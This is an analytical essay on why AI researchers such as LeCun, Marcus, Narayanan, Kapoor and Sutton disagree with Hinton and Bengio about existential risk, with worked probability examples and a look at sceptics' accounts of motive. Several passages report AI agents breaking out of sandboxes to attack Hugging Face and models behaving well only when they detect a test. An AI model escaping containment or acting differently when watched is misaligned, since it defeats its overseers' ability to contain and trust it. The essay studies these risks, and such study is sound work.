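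That September, a group of mathematicians argued that they were in a better position. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, the Oxford mathematician Ben Green (2026) introduced a letter to the president of Britain's national academy of science from 42 of its fellows and foreign members. Responding to people who suspected that the alarm was hype from AI companies, he wrote that mathematicians can "see independently" that the speed of AI development is very worrying. Terence Tao, who published Green's post on his blog, supported the letter but was ineligible to sign because he had worked with the AI industry.

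Green is right about mathematics. If a company exaggerated what its models could prove, mathematicians would be the most likely to notice, and excluding those with industry ties makes their judgement more credible. But Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* quotes passages that go well beyond mathematics. The signatories inferred from the models' mathematical ability that comparable strength in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons was highly likely. They also cited warnings about extinction from former AI company employees, and said progress in their own field had persuaded them not to dismiss these as hype.

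The letter therefore gives independent support to the claim that AI is improving very quickly, but much less to the claim that it might kill everyone. If you have already taken Coxon's warning into account, treating the whole letter as separate confirmation would count it twice. The number of signatories soon rose to almost 200, but this doesn't matter much because most of them were presumably reacting to the same few mathematical results.

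Researchers also affect one another's probability estimates. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* asks where these estimates come from and calls the people making them a "very, very strange niche community". In a small community, people's estimates can converge without anyone learning anything about AI. Suppose five colleagues put the risk at 90%, 50%, 20%, 10% and 5%, an average of 35%. If each moves halfway towards the average out of respect for the others, the lowest estimate rises from 5% to 20%, and a journalist could accurately report that all five put the risk at 20% or more.

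Each scientist can sensibly adjust an estimate to take account of other people's views, as Bengio recommends. But to combine several people's opinions, we need to know what each of them thought before adjusting. We should therefore use Hinton's estimate of above 50% rather than his lower one, which would count the views of people he knows a second time. Sceptics who take comfort from one another's confidence create the same problem.

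## Why did the same language models leave other senior researchers unmoved?

Yann LeCun has seen the same language models as Hinton and Bengio, but he is the only one of the three Turing Award winners who is not deeply concerned, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). Aidan Gomez, who helped write the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, was also unmoved. In 2023 he told O'Brien that the fearmongering about such models relied on "extraordinary leaps of imagination and reasoning". Both men understand the technology as well as anyone, so ignorance can't explain why they disagree with their worried colleagues.

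### How can one chatbot move A and not B?

Suppose two experts, A and B, estimate the chance that current methods will soon reach human-level AI. Before ChatGPT and GPT-4 are released, A says 30% and B says 2%. After the release, A thinks that models this good had an 80% chance of appearing by now if current methods are on course for human-level AI, and a 10% chance if they are not. For A, the models were therefore eight times as likely to appear if current methods are on course. B had expected fluent chatbots either way and puts the two chances at 80% and 60%, a ratio of about 1.33.

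A and B both do the arithmetic correctly. A starts with odds of 3 to 7, and multiplying by eight gives 24 to 7, or about 77%. B starts with odds of 2 to 98, and multiplying by 1.33 gives 2.66 to 98, which is still under 3%.

They also disagree about what would happen next. A puts the chance that people would lose control of a human-level system at 40%, and B puts it at 5%. The table shows each person's estimate of the overall risk, and what B's would be after adopting one of A's opinions.

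| | Chance before the models | Ratio | Chance after | Chance of losing control | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 8 | 77% | 40% | 31% |
| B | 2% | 1.33 | 2.6% | 5% | 0.13% |
| B with A's ratio | 2% | 8 | 14% | 5% | 0.7% |
| B with A's starting point | 30% | 1.33 | 36% | 5% | 1.8% |
| B with A's view of control | 2% | 1.33 | 2.6% | 40% | 1.1% |

Persuading B on one point would still leave B's estimate far from A's, whereas A's estimate would fall from 31% to about 4% if A accepted B's view on control alone.

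B may be reasonable, since someone who starts at 2% should need a lot of evidence. But if B accepted A's ratio, two more equally strong, independent surprises would raise B's estimate from 14% to 57% and then to 91%. A sceptic who is still calm after several years of progress must therefore think the progress was about as likely either way, or have a reason for calm that doesn't depend on what the models can do. LeCun has reasons of both kinds.

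### Yann LeCun: text is not enough

LeCun concludes that success with language tells us little about whether a machine can understand the physical world. A language model chooses from a limited list of words, so it can give each one a probability, but nobody can list everything that might happen next in a video. The Decoder reports that LeCun said, in a debate with Google DeepMind physicist Adam Brown, that attempts to predict video pixel by pixel had been failing for 20 years. In slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) wrote that any 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours and any 10-year-old can learn to clear the dinner table in one attempt.

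LeCun also compares how much data children and machines receive. A large language model might train on 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. The Decoder reports his estimate that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data, roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, through the optic nerve at 20 megabytes a second. At that rate, a child awake for 11 hours a day would reach 10¹⁴ bytes in about four months and receive over ten times as much by age four. Correcting this inconsistency strengthens LeCun's argument, because the child would then have received far more data through sight than the model received from text.

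However, bytes measure how much data arrives, not how much anyone can learn from it. A child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives 72 billion bytes on this measure and learns almost nothing. Children born blind also learn to reason, so intelligence can't require a huge quantity of visual data.

LeCun thinks machines need a world model, which predicts what state the world will be in after a given action. A system with a good one could plan as follows:

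1. It observes the current state of the world.
2. It imagines an action and predicts the result.
3. It does the same for many other actions, or sequences of actions.
4. It chooses the sequence whose predicted result best meets its objective.

His proposed design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), would learn an abstract description of a scene and predict at that level rather than predicting every pixel. In a similar way, you can plan a walk to the kitchen without working out what each muscle will do.

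In the debate, Adam Brown replied that simple rules can produce complicated results. Evolution selects organisms only for leaving offspring, and it produced brains. Similarly, training a network to predict text has produced models that solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. This is a good reply to the claim that predicting words can never lead to reasoning, but a weaker one to LeCun's point about the physical world, because a mathematics problem, like ordinary text, is made of symbols from a limited list.

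LeCun's theory led him to expect that machines would do well with language and badly with the physical world. He thinks this has happened, so he gives the new models little weight.

### Would LeCun's own machines be safe?

LeCun thinks human-level AI is possible and may not be very distant. The forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* reproduces slides in which he writes that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he is optimistic that human-level AI could arrive within 5 to 10 years, though probably through new designs. In 2023, Bengio estimated 5 to 20 years.

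This means LeCun needs another reason to be calm. Suppose B gives an extra 30% chance that some new method will reach human-level AI in the same period, bringing the total to about 33%. With a 5% chance of losing control, the overall risk is 1.6%, but with A's 40% it is 13%. B's doubts about language models then hardly affect the risk, which depends almost entirely on whether people could control the new kind of machine.

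LeCun thinks future AI systems could be made safe through their design, rather than through fine-tuning, in which developers adjust a finished model until it behaves better. His systems would be "objective-driven", meaning they would choose actions to achieve goals their designers had built in, while obeying guardrails that rule some actions out. He compares the guardrails to the social inhibitions that evolution gave people.

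A guardrail is better than hoping that a model has picked up good habits from text, but someone has to write it, and the system has to predict which actions would violate it. A household robot with a rule against injuring people would make those predictions with a world model that it learned for itself. If that model doesn't include allergies, the robot could serve peanuts to an allergic guest because it would predict no injury. Russell's warning about objectives that omit something important and Bengio's about systems that search for loopholes also apply here. These objections show that the design has not yet solved the control problem, though they don't show that it would fail.

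LeCun told The Decoder's debate audience that language models pose no existential threat at present because they can't really plan, but he is trying to build machines that can. If he succeeds, he will remove one of his reasons for not worrying, and people will have to rely on the guardrails.

He usually compares AI to aircraft, which engineers have made very safe, partly by studying crashes. A crash doesn't stop anyone from building a better plane. The comparison works if AI improves gradually enough for people to learn from small accidents, but not if they can't recover from the first serious one.

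### Gary Marcus and Rodney Brooks: fluent but unreliable

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, has argued with Hinton for thirty years about how intelligent neural networks are. After Hinton appeared on the television programme *60 Minutes* in 2023, Marcus answered the interview almost line by line in an imaginary three-way conversation (Marcus, in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*).

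Marcus disputed Hinton's claim that predicting the next word requires understanding. He replied that with a large enough database, you could do a half-decent job by finding the most similar sentence and copying what came after it. He said he could do this in Ancient Greek without understanding any Greek. He admitted that language models do more than look things up, but his example shows that fairly good prediction is possible without understanding. Hinton's claim is stronger when the prediction has to be very accurate, or when the question is new and no database contains the answer.

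Marcus also complained that the programme showed GPT-4 solving Hinton's puzzle about house painting but never showed a failure. At the time, a model could correctly name Mary Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother and still fail to name Mary Pfeiffer's son. Another model answered that two pounds of feathers weighed less than one pound of bricks. Marcus reminded Hinton of his 2016 claim that we should obviously stop training radiologists, and pointed out that seven years later machines had replaced none of them.

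The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba, has long warned against a related mistake. When a person does something difficult, we can safely assume that they can do many easier things, and we wrongly assume the same of machines. Someone who passes the bar exam can almost certainly load a dishwasher, but a language model passing the exam is no evidence that it could control a robot well enough to load one. For Brooks and Marcus, the likelihood ratio is low because impressive language is common among systems that are nowhere near human level.

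Unreliability matters most in long tasks. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, it will finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% it will finish 90% of the time. So a model can do very well in a short conversation and still be unable to do a week's work. But a modest improvement in reliability can also make a system much more capable quite suddenly, which should worry sceptics who base their view on the mistakes models make today.

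Alexander makes a similar complaint about Steven Pinker, who he says has doubted at each stage that AI would get much more intelligent. Alexander argues that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point the models will pass us. The first claim is hard to deny. The others assume that progress will continue, and even if it does, models could keep improving without ever reaching our level. Still, anyone who cited a specific mistake in 2023 as evidence of a deep limit should check whether newer models make it.

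Marcus doubts that human-level AI is near because today's systems are unreliable, but their unreliability is also one of his reasons for alarm. In an imagined conversation with Hinton, he said that AI systems might escape control because they are smarter than us, but also because they don't know what they are doing. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), Marcus says that his p(doom) is low but his "p(dystopia)" is high. He fears pathogens that people design with AI, wars that start from disinformation, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure.

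Marcus disagrees with Hinton and Bengio about extinction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he accepts that machines will presumably be superintelligent eventually. He doubts that they will try to take over any time soon, and argues that even a hostile superintelligence would need a way to kill everyone. People live all over the world, vary genetically and would fight back, so he expects casualties but not annihilation. He says nobody has given a sophisticated explanation of how the last survivors would die.

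This demand is reasonable, and it counts against people who assume that a takeover would automatically cause extinction. But even if Marcus is right about extinction, the survivors might never regain control, which would still be an existential catastrophe. Bengio also tries to answer him with the example of a biological weapon, though it doesn't show that nobody would survive.

### Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor: ability is not power

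Marcus thinks people are rapidly giving unreliable machines too much power. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to hand over power slowly enough to stay in charge. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but which nobody treats as a separate species. They call AI "normal" to describe it as it is now, to predict its foreseeable future and to advise people on how to treat it.

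Their argument depends on a distinction between what a system can do and what it has the power to do. A model might be able to run a hospital's pharmacy perfectly, but it has no power over the pharmacy until the hospital connects it to the stock and lets it issue prescriptions. The hospital will want trials, insurance and somebody to blame. In slides for a talk at a World Bank conference, Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the process into four stages and gives an example of each:

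- **Methods.** Researchers invent large language models.
- **Products.** Companies turn them into something usable, such as an AI code editor.
- **Early adoption.** Individuals use the editor to make simple apps.
- **Adaptation.** People reorganise around the technology, and software becomes extremely personalised.

He stresses the big gap between models and products, and says that tests of a model don't show whether a product will be useful. A course page at Aalborg University summarises the conclusion that AI's effects will unfold over decades and that existing institutions are enough to keep AI under human control.

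Narayanan and Kapoor could accept A's 77% in the example and still disagree about the risk, because they dispute the step from capability to danger. Another impressive model would do little to refute their view, which makes it more robust than LeCun's or Marcus's.

They want governments to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply by oliviahelens. They oppose drastic measures based on the fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence, because these would make things worse if AI turned out to be normal. A country with good hospitals, secure computers and several competing AI companies is better prepared for many different accidents, so resilience is a sensible policy even for someone much more worried than they are.

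The reply concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. However, the version on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that if AI's effects arrive gradually, it does not follow that AI is continuous with past technologies, because the effects might be slow at first and much faster later.

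Narayanan and Kapoor have a good argument that AI will not take over the economy overnight, but it is less reassuring about what could happen inside the companies that build AI. Slow adoption protects people from systems that need customers before they can do harm, and some dangerous systems might not need any. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before anybody had turned them into a product. An AI company can also use its own models for research without waiting for hospitals or banks to trust them, and Christiano expects the danger to begin with that use.

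Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also assumes that people will want to keep control. Suppose a bank can let an AI system approve loans immediately or have a person check each decision first. If its competitors drop the check and take its customers, the bank may drop it too. The system would then have gained power because people gave it that power, as Narayanan and Kapoor say must happen, but this doesn't mean that anyone could easily take it back.

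### Richard Sutton: what if they replace us?

Richard Sutton, who helped found the field of reinforcement learning (training systems through rewards), is calm for a different reason. He expects machines to succeed humanity eventually and thinks this need not be bad, so he could agree with Hinton about nearly every fact and still not share his fear.

Sutton would object to the sixth premise of Carlsmith's argument, that the permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. He could accept the first five, including the loss itself. Bostrom's definition allows this position, because machines that people built would also be intelligent life that originated on Earth.

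Suppose a third expert, C, agrees with A about every number but thinks that half the futures in which people lose control would be good ones, because the machines would carry on something worthwhile. C would then put the chance of a bad outcome at about 15%, compared with A's 31%. They disagree about whether human control matters for its own sake, which no experiment on a language model could settle.

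But C's view is only partly a matter of values, because a lot also depends on what the successors would be like. Many people might be glad of successors that were conscious, curious and kind, but even someone with no special attachment to human beings should be horrified by ones that felt nothing and filled the universe with paperclips. Hinton and Bengio think nobody knows how to choose which kind we would get, and Sutton's attitude to succession doesn't make that choice any easier.

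The people alive during a handover to AI would also matter. A parent can hope their children will one day run the family business without wanting them to seize it next week. Hofstadter similarly distinguished a slow handover from a sudden one.

Zvi writes in *AI #197* that by December 2026 many people had joined him in opposing "handoverism", the view that we should give the future to AI. But he admits that once a superintelligence exists, there will be strong pressure to hand over control, and that every known alternative looks even worse in some way. If he is right, people could lose control without agreeing with Sutton.

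### What did they say in 2026?

LeCun repeated his case throughout the year. In April he told an audience at Brown University that "AI sucks" and that almost none of the new AI agents could predict the results of their own actions, which might make them dangerous. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) also reports that his company, AMI Labs, had raised over $1 billion to develop world models. He said that within five years we might, at the very best, be convinced that we were on a good path to human-level intelligence, a more cautious forecast than the one Digital Watch reports. At a conference that summer he accepted that language models could write code but called them "completely useless" with real-world signals such as video and industrial sensors (French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026)).

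The attack on Hugging Face did not move him. He told Forlini that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked, and blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off computer environments meant to contain them. Bengio, by contrast, called such autonomous action the central threat in The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), and warned of agents that could get through any company's defences.

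LeCun interprets the same evidence differently. He thinks almost any agent with those instructions would have got out of such a badly built sandbox, so its escape is weak evidence about its goals. He called the incidents "totally preventable", and he is right that a better sandbox would probably have prevented the attack. But the instructions did not tell the agents to deceive the researchers. A more capable system would also need an even better sandbox, so the fact that these incidents were preventable is reassuring only if people prevent similar ones in future.

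In September LeCun told students in Paris that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) notes that he and Amodei disagree about the technology as well as the risk. In Seoul in October, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and argued that AI improves gradually in different fields, so no superhuman system could suddenly appear and rule us.

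According to the Korean news site iNews24, he said there that developers could fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, although he had earlier presented fine-tuning as the wrong way to make AI safe. Presumably he thinks it is good enough for systems as limited as these. iNews24 also reported him saying that current AI only reproduces human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development.

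That exception matters because mathematics and software are two of the main skills AI research requires. A model that could do original work in both might speed up the search for better designs, perhaps including LeCun's own, even if it could never clear a table. LeCun did not draw this conclusion. In an interview with the magazine Le Point, which Clubic's *IA : non, le bain de sang dans l'emploi n'aura pas lieu* summarises, he said that AI smarter than people was still very far off and that AI could automate only a small proportion of tasks. He recalled that companies had claimed in the mid-2010s to be about to solve self-driving, and that ten years later they had not.

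Marcus changed his mind about what to do. When he testified to the US Senate in 2023, he was optimistic that it would act. In September 2026 he wrote that he had lost faith in the government and called for a public boycott of generative AI. He wanted companies to stop building, or at least deploying, systems they couldn't trust, and to stop giving such systems internet access. He was responding partly to Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. His views on extinction did not change, and he told readers not to worry about it much.

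He also explains the recent progress without changing his view of neural networks. He argues that since late 2023 companies have improved their products by surrounding the models with conventional programs, called harnesses, which check, organise and carry out what the models propose. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), whose writer builds such systems, says that until 2025 a model left to work alone for ten steps would go off course. The article describes an accidental leak in March 2026 of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The leak did not include the model, and researchers estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out.

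Marcus has a point about forecasting, because if much of the progress came from better harnesses, we can't assume that making the models bigger will produce as much again. But the proportion of code is a poor measure of how much each part contributes, since the same harness around a much weaker model would achieve far less. An agent that breaks into a company is also about as dangerous whether its skill came from the network or from the program around it.

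On 13 November, Marcus (2026) was still warning in *The great Generative AI unraveling* about unreliability and poor profits. He accepted that one could argue things were improving, but thought they might not improve fast enough to justify the trillions investors were spending. This judgement is about financial returns, and a technology can be dangerous even if it disappoints its investors.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley, was also unmoved. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he called superintelligence a science-fiction term, though not an absurd idea, and said it was very harmful for such talk to dominate public debate. He treats AI as an economic and social phenomenon, a view close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. Authors Alliance announced in January that Kapoor would discuss their thesis at a live podcast recording (*Future Knowledge live recording*, 2026).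 That was six months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the event doesn't show whether the attack changed his mind.

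## How do sceptics explain the changes of mind?

LeCun, Marcus and other unmoved researchers argue that their worried colleagues are wrong about AI. Some sceptics also try to explain how such able scientists came to be wrong, suggesting that fluent chatbots fooled them, that guilt drove them, or that somebody benefits from public fear.

Explanations like these are easy to invent, because nobody can observe another person's motives. But most of them predict something we can check, such as when a scientist would become worried, or which colleagues would too.

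### Did fluent text fool them?

The linguist Emily Bender and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru have called language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase Marcus cited in his reply to *60 Minutes*. They mean that a model strings together words that often occur near each other, and the reader supplies the meaning. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher who runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, made a similar point in May 2023, the week Hinton's departure from Google became news. She said in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’* that people fall into "a kind of trance" when a system seems to listen to them. She compared this to children telling ghost stories until they are all terrified. LeCun told his audience at Brown University in 2026 that systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart".

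This certainly happens. On *60 Minutes*, Google's chatbot Bard wrote a moving story from the six words "For sale. Baby shoes. Never worn." The presenter, Scott Pelley, said he was rarely speechless. Marcus pointed out that the six words are a famous story, sometimes attributed to Hemingway, and that it has about 21 million Google results. Bard had probably learned from a lot of writing about it.

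If fluent text is what alarmed these scientists, the most worried should be those who credit the models with the most understanding. Hinton fits this pattern. He told Pelley that GPT-4 "definitely understands", and that chatbots have experiences in the same sense as people, though he thought they probably had little self-awareness so far. In 2026 he was still arguing that chatbots are aware, which makes him an outlier in his field, according to Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*. The same article quotes the science fiction author Ted Chiang, who compares believing that a language model is conscious to believing that a very convincing deepfake is real.

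This explanation fits the others less well. Bengio looked for ChatGPT's failures, and found some, before he became worried. Hofstadter had been warning people about the Eliza effect for years, although knowing about it may not have protected him from it.

Hinton could also be wrong about awareness and right about the danger. One of his arguments for awareness is that models can recognise when someone is testing them. Big Technology reports that critics think a model could do this without experiencing anything. They may be right, but a model that behaves well only when it detects a test is dangerous whether or not it has experiences. The attack on Hugging Face is even harder to dismiss as an illusion, because the agents broke into a real company.

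### Regret and the Oppenheimer role

Whittaker called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour". The economist Joshua Gans called Hinton's change of mind a "Dr Frankenstein moment". *60 Minutes* compared him, more flatteringly, to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb and later campaigned against the hydrogen bomb. The narration doesn't make clear whether Hinton or the programme came up with this comparison.

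Warning about AI might appeal to an ageing scientist because it can relieve guilt and remind people how important his work was. But if regret caused his change of mind, we should find that his remorse came before his new belief.

Hinton doesn't sound as if he is seeking forgiveness. Fortune reported that he told the New York Times he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. Gans found this unconvincing, since very few people had committed to neural networks for thirty years. Gans has a point, but someone who wanted to seem penitent would probably not have offered an excuse. *60 Minutes* reported that Hinton had no regrets, because of AI's potential for good.

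Hinton could also have taken on the role of Oppenheimer years earlier. In 2015 he told Bostrom that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet", echoing Oppenheimer's remark that scientists go ahead with whatever is "technically sweet", but he continued his work for another eight years.

Retirement may explain when Hinton spoke out, but it doesn't explain his belief in the danger, because he had written to Grosse about it months before he left Google.

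Bengio sounds more regretful, but his distress seems to have been a result of his new belief, not its cause. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that he felt desperate three years earlier, and that this was "roughly when I started to understand the possibility of catastrophic risks". Before then he had thought his work was good for the world, so he had little to feel guilty about.

Part of Bengio's reputation for regret also comes from the press. In 2023, a VentureBeat interviewer asking the computer scientist Kyunghyun Cho about Bengio claimed that Bengio felt "lost". Bengio says he never said that.

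### Hero scientists

Cho, who teaches at New York University and once worked under Bengio, helped develop the translation methods that led to the transformer. He told VentureBeat that he had immense respect for Bengio and Hinton, but that "they're all just individuals" and the press was treating them as heroes. He said that thousands of people had developed AI over decades, yet the organisers of open letters always put the same two names at the top.

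This is a better explanation of why the public listened to Hinton and Bengio than of why the two men changed their minds. In May 2023 more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) names three of the signatories, Hinton, Altman and Amodei, when it describes the statement.

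Cho also argued that a warning combines two judgements, how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be, and that both are subjective. I think he is right about how bad an outcome would be, but only half right about how likely it is. Nobody can test a forecast of extinction in advance, but we can check how accurate a person's earlier forecasts were. Cho says he himself seldom tells people how risky he thinks AI is, because his own authority is "not well-calibrated".

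### The radiology forecast

Hinton's most famous forecast, that we should stop training radiologists, has failed, and Marcus reminded him of it. Gans, who dates the remark to a 2017 conference in Toronto, not to 2016, says Hinton regarded the prospect as business as usual, not bad news.

Sceptics use the forecast to argue that an expert on neural networks isn't an expert on what they will do to the world, and the details support them. Hinton told *60 Minutes* that AI was already comparable with radiologists at understanding medical images. Marcus replied that the best results still came from combining machines with people, because radiologists are better at understanding case files and notes. So Hinton may have been roughly right about how well AI could read images but wrong about what that meant for radiologists' jobs. When he warns about extinction, he also infers what will happen from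 what a machine can do, and he could be making the same mistake.

However, Hinton has also underestimated AI. He was too early in predicting that machines would replace radiologists, but he also thought it might take a hundred years to get as far as ChatGPT. Errors in both directions are a reason to be less sure of anything he predicts, including his old prediction that there was plenty of time.

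Gans doubts that we should leave philosophy and AI policy to the people who invented the technology. He describes a paper in which the economist Chad Jones assumes that AI might kill everyone and that people can stop developing it. Jones finds that it can still be worth continuing for a while, because people would enjoy the wealth in the meantime. In some of his cases, people should continue for decades if the risk is 1% a year, but stop at once if it is 2%. Many readers will reject the first conclusion, because a risk of 1% a year adds up to about a one in three chance of extinction over forty years. But whether they accept it depends on how much they value wealth and survival. Hinton's expertise doesn't help with that, and neither he nor anyone else could tell a 1% risk from a 2% one.

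### Why did Hinton say nothing about Gebru?

In 2020 Gebru was a leader of Google's Ethical AI group. She and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini had shown that facial recognition software misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, compared with 0.8% for white men. She then worked on a paper about the dangers of large language models. Google wanted its employees to take their names off it. Gebru set conditions for removing hers and said she would consider resigning if Google did not meet them. She says Google then fired her, while Google maintained that she resigned.

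Whittaker says that Hinton did not support Gebru or the Google employees who had organised against the company's military contracts. She argues that people can only raise concerns effectively if it is safe to do so, and that senior colleagues who stay silent make it less safe. When CNN asked Hinton about Gebru in 2023, he said that her concerns weren't as "existentially serious" as his own.

Hinton told Rolling Stone India that he had no interactions with Gebru at Google, and that he decided not to comment because colleagues he trusted disagreed about what had happened. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fully excuse his silence. Kahn (2020) reported that by the morning of 4 December, days after Gebru left, more than 1,400 people, including nearly 600 Google employees, had signed a letter in solidarity with her. Many signatories had much less job security than Hinton, and he could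 have asked Google to handle the dispute fairly without taking a side. Still, his silence is evidence about his courage or his priorities in 2020, not about whether AI systems could take over.

Whittaker complains more broadly that talk of extinction distracts people from harms already happening and from the few corporations that control the technology. Cho agrees that such talk is "sucking the air out of the room". He was disappointed that a Senate hearing produced no proposals about present harms, even when a senator raised the military use of AI.

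Bengio worked on these problems before he began warning about extinction, which we would not expect if he were using extinction to avoid them. He helped produce the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018, then led an international working group on the subject from 2020 to 2022. The journalist Garrison Lovely calls him a counterexample for this reason, and reports that Bengio doesn't think people have to choose between the two concerns. Hinton has done less on these problems, though he told Rolling Stone India that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently".

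Whittaker also suggested a personal motive. She thinks that present harms don't threaten rich men like Hinton, and that superintelligence frightens them because they would no longer be the most powerful beings in the world. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's AI ethics team, told Rolling Stone India that people who fear extinction tend to be white, male or wealthy enough to escape structural inequality.

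Being a successful white man may help to explain how someone ranks the risks of AI. But LeCun, Marcus and Brooks are successful white men too, and none of them expects AI to kill everyone, so background can't explain why Hinton disagrees with them. Hinton's fears also weren't only about his own status, since he was already predicting in 2015 that governments would use AI to terrorise people.

### Who profits from fear?

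Andrew Ng offers a commercial explanation. He co-founded Google Brain, Google's main AI research team, and taught Altman machine learning at Stanford. In October 2023 he said talk of an existential threat was vastly exaggerated, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). He has argued that big AI companies stand to gain from such fear, because it encourages strict regulation that smaller competitors can't afford. If a licence cost $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would hardly notice, but a start-up might have to close.

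If the theory is right, the people who would gain from such rules should be the most alarmed. It fits best for the heads of large AI companies, such as Altman, who signed the 2023 statement, but even there the evidence is mixed. Forlini reports that LeCun, who is as sceptical as Ng, called the executives' warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". A warning could drive away customers and still help to keep out competitors, so LeCun and Ng don't strictly contradict each other. But if LeCun is right, the companies would be losing customers to get a regulation passed.

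Ng's explanation doesn't fit Hinton. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI* reports that he gave up a senior position at Google and said there were things he couldn't do "as long as I'm paid by Google". Whittaker suggests that Hinton has invested in many AI start-ups. If so, Ng's argument implies that strict regulation would probably cost him money. The explanation doesn't fit Hofstadter either, because he is a university professor who dislikes the technology and has no AI product to protect.

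### A movement with money

Other sceptics look at who paid for the ideas to spread. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members think AI risk should be a priority. Cho told VentureBeat that the movement was "driving the whole thing", and that too many people in Silicon Valley had a saviour complex. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues made a similar case in scholarly work in 2024, describing a funded movement that supplied the ideas.

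Much of this is true. The Center for AI Safety, which released the 2023 statement, told VentureBeat that over 90% of its funding came from Open Philanthropy. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from two donors in the movement, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy also employed Carlsmith when he wrote his six-premise argument.

But if the effective altruism movement had persuaded the scientists, they should have become worried soon after they met its ideas. Aaronson became worried years after talking to Yudkowsky, and Hinton years after talking to Bostrom. Hinton's argument about copying came from his own failure to build a good analogue computer. I. J. Good wrote about extermination by machines in 1959, long before the movement existed.

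Money may have had a less direct effect. Years of grants, conferences and research posts probably helped make AI safety a respectable field, and Aaronson admits that this respectability mattered to him. That could explain why some scientists felt able to speak, but the funding would have drawn much less attention to the field if the models hadn't improved.

LeCun has been the harshest critic of the movement. TIME's *Yann LeCun* quotes him comparing fears about extinction to an "apocalyptic cult". In October 2026 he told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and that effective altruists inside AI companies suffer from a "paranoia" that leads to bad decisions. He called Amodei "completely deluded", and pointed out that Amodei's sister is married to a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Amodei denies being an effective altruist.

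Forlini also mentions a Financial Times report that some staff at AI companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling because they feared their work could cause serious harm. LeCun treats such distress as a sign of bad judgement. But anyone who believed their work might kill people would be distressed, so the distress doesn't show that the belief is irrational.

These remarks are about people in AI safety, especially inside the companies, and neither Hinton nor Bengio works for an AI company. LeCun discussed the two of them in May 2026 on Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*, an episode whose full title also includes "Why Hinton is Wrong". Most of the episode is about technology, including his view that language models are intrinsically unsafe. His claim that language fools us explains Hinton's and Bengio's changes of mind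 better than anything he has said about effective altruism, because it applies to people who had no connection with the movement.

### Do the sceptics have motives too?

Bengio's account of motivated reasoning can also be applied to the sceptics. Researchers who have spent their lives on AI want to believe that it does good, and their reputations or companies may depend on its doing so. Ng founded an AI education company. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs a company that will look much more valuable if he is right that language models are a dead end.

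We should apply the same test to the theory that people dismiss the risk because of their financial interests. LeCun's company can't explain his lack of concern, because he was already arguing against such fears in Scientific American in 2019. In 2023 he said he supported regulating products but saw no point in regulating research, which Fortune presented as the same optimistic position. His job at Meta might have influenced him, but Hinton held a similar job at Google and reached the opposite conclusion. If the theory were right, the people with the most to lose should also be the most dismissive, but Amodei and Altman have warned about extinction while running companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

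Self-interest surely affects people on both sides, but it does a poor job of predicting which side they will be on.

### When does a motive matter?

Explaining why someone holds a belief doesn't show that the belief is false, even if the explanation is correct. If a tenant who hates her landlord reports a gas leak, her dislike may explain why she went looking for one, but an engineer can still test the pipes, and her feelings won't affect the result.

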